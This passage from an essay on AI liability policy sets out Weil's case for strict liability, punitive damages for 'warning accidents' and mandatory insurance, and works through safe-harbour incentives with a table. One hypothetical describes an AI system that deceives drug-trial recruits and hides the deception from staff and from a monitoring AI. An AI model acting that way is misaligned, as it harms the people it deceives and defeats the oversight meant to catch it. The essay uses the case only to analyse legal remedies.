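Weil treats AI risk as an externality, for which the usual remedy is a tax. Carbon dioxide can be taxed this way because a government can measure each ton, though it can't trace a flood to any particular factory. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because nobody can measure the risk a laboratory creates on a given day, but when an AI system hurts someone, a court can often trace the harm to its makers.

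He also expects regulators to write some rules that are too strict and others that are too lax. He argues that the rules clearly worth having are ones developers would probably follow anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. The developers in the first row of the table expect to pay, but those in the second do not. Under-enforcement makes the second row more realistic for many harms.

Weil's argument about research is stronger. A regulator can't require safety methods that nobody has discovered yet, but strict liability rewards developers for discovering them. Van der Merwe and his co-authors accept that only strict liability does this, but worry that it would slow innovation.

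Their main objection is that tort law can't deal with very large harms. Weil responds by proposing punitive damages for warning accidents. In one of his examples, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving them, and hides the deception from the staff and from another AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

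At 200 times each participant's loss, such an award would run into the constitutional limits, and a jury would struggle to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that a regulator also has to guess the size of the risk, and before any system has failed. But a regulator can work with a rougher estimate than a jury, which has to settle on a specific figure. To decide whether to require a $200 million safeguard that halves the risk, the regulator only has to know whether the expected harm exceeds $400 million.

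The intrusion into Hugging Face was the kind of warning accident that Weil's proposal relies on, but the economic loss rule would probably have blocked even a claim for the company's ordinary losses. Punitive damages require a valid claim, so Weil's proposal would fail in such a case unless a legislature also changed the economic loss rule.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors also point out that tort law changes slowly and that overconfident developers may ignore the risk of being sued. Weil agrees that both are serious problems. He wants legislatures to enact strict liability and the new punitive damages, and to require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover its own liability couldn't release its model. He admits that this is partly regulation. Insurers would then decide who may release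 a model, which the other side thinks is a government agency's job.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors disagree more sharply with Weil about the Price-Anderson Act. They see the nuclear insurance law as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make reactors safe but not advanced AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst disasters themselves or through private insurers.

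Weil concedes that American courts can't easily collect from a foreign developer, and he doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's judgments. He also concedes that private suits would lose much of their effect if governments took over the laboratories. Even a careful company may be unable to stop another country's spies from stealing its models, so he would add some security rules and direct government help.

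### How a safe harbour changes safety effort

A safe harbour shields a company from some liability if it meets a stated standard. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a developer owes nothing for the remaining harm if it spends a set amount on approved safety work, and is strictly liable otherwise. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice, in millions of dollars.

| Share of harm that victims collect | Spending without a safe harbour | Spending with one at 10 | Spending with one at 30 |
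|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A lax standard of $10 million is harmful when lawsuits work well, because the developer cuts its spending from $30 million to $10 million and expected harm rises from $20 million to $60 million. When victims collect only 20%, the same standard helps, because a developer that would have spent nothing spends $10 million to be free of lawsuits. A standard of $30 million raises spending in the middle row. In the last row the developer ignores it, because paying the expected $20 million in damages costs less than meeting the standard.

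A safe harbour attracts companies only to the extent that they fear the lawsuits it protects against. If a legislature first made it harder to sue and then offered protection to careful companies, few would accept the offer.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers certainty. In the earlier example, the developer spent $20 million when courts were unpredictable and $40 million when they were fairly predictable. A clear safe harbour set at $30 million would have led it to spend that amount in both cases. But like negligence, it would leave victims to bear the harm that remains.

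The standard also has to keep up with the technology, because a developer inside a safe harbour has no reason to adopt a better method until the standard requires it. Developers will favour safeguards that the certifier checks over those that work better but are hard to measure.

California's SB 813, as lawmakers considered it in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against suits over injury and property damage. Legislators could instead have made certification evidence of reasonable care that a jury was free to reject. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations this way. Developers would get less certainty from certification, but a victim could still win by showing that the certifier had missed an obvious flaw.

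Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing or review and otherwise substantially follows the federal risk management framework. Only the attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't help against an injured person's suit. It would be more useful to protect developers from punitive damages if they test for a flaw, report it and fix it promptly. They would then have less to fear from their own test results, and victims would still receive full compensation.
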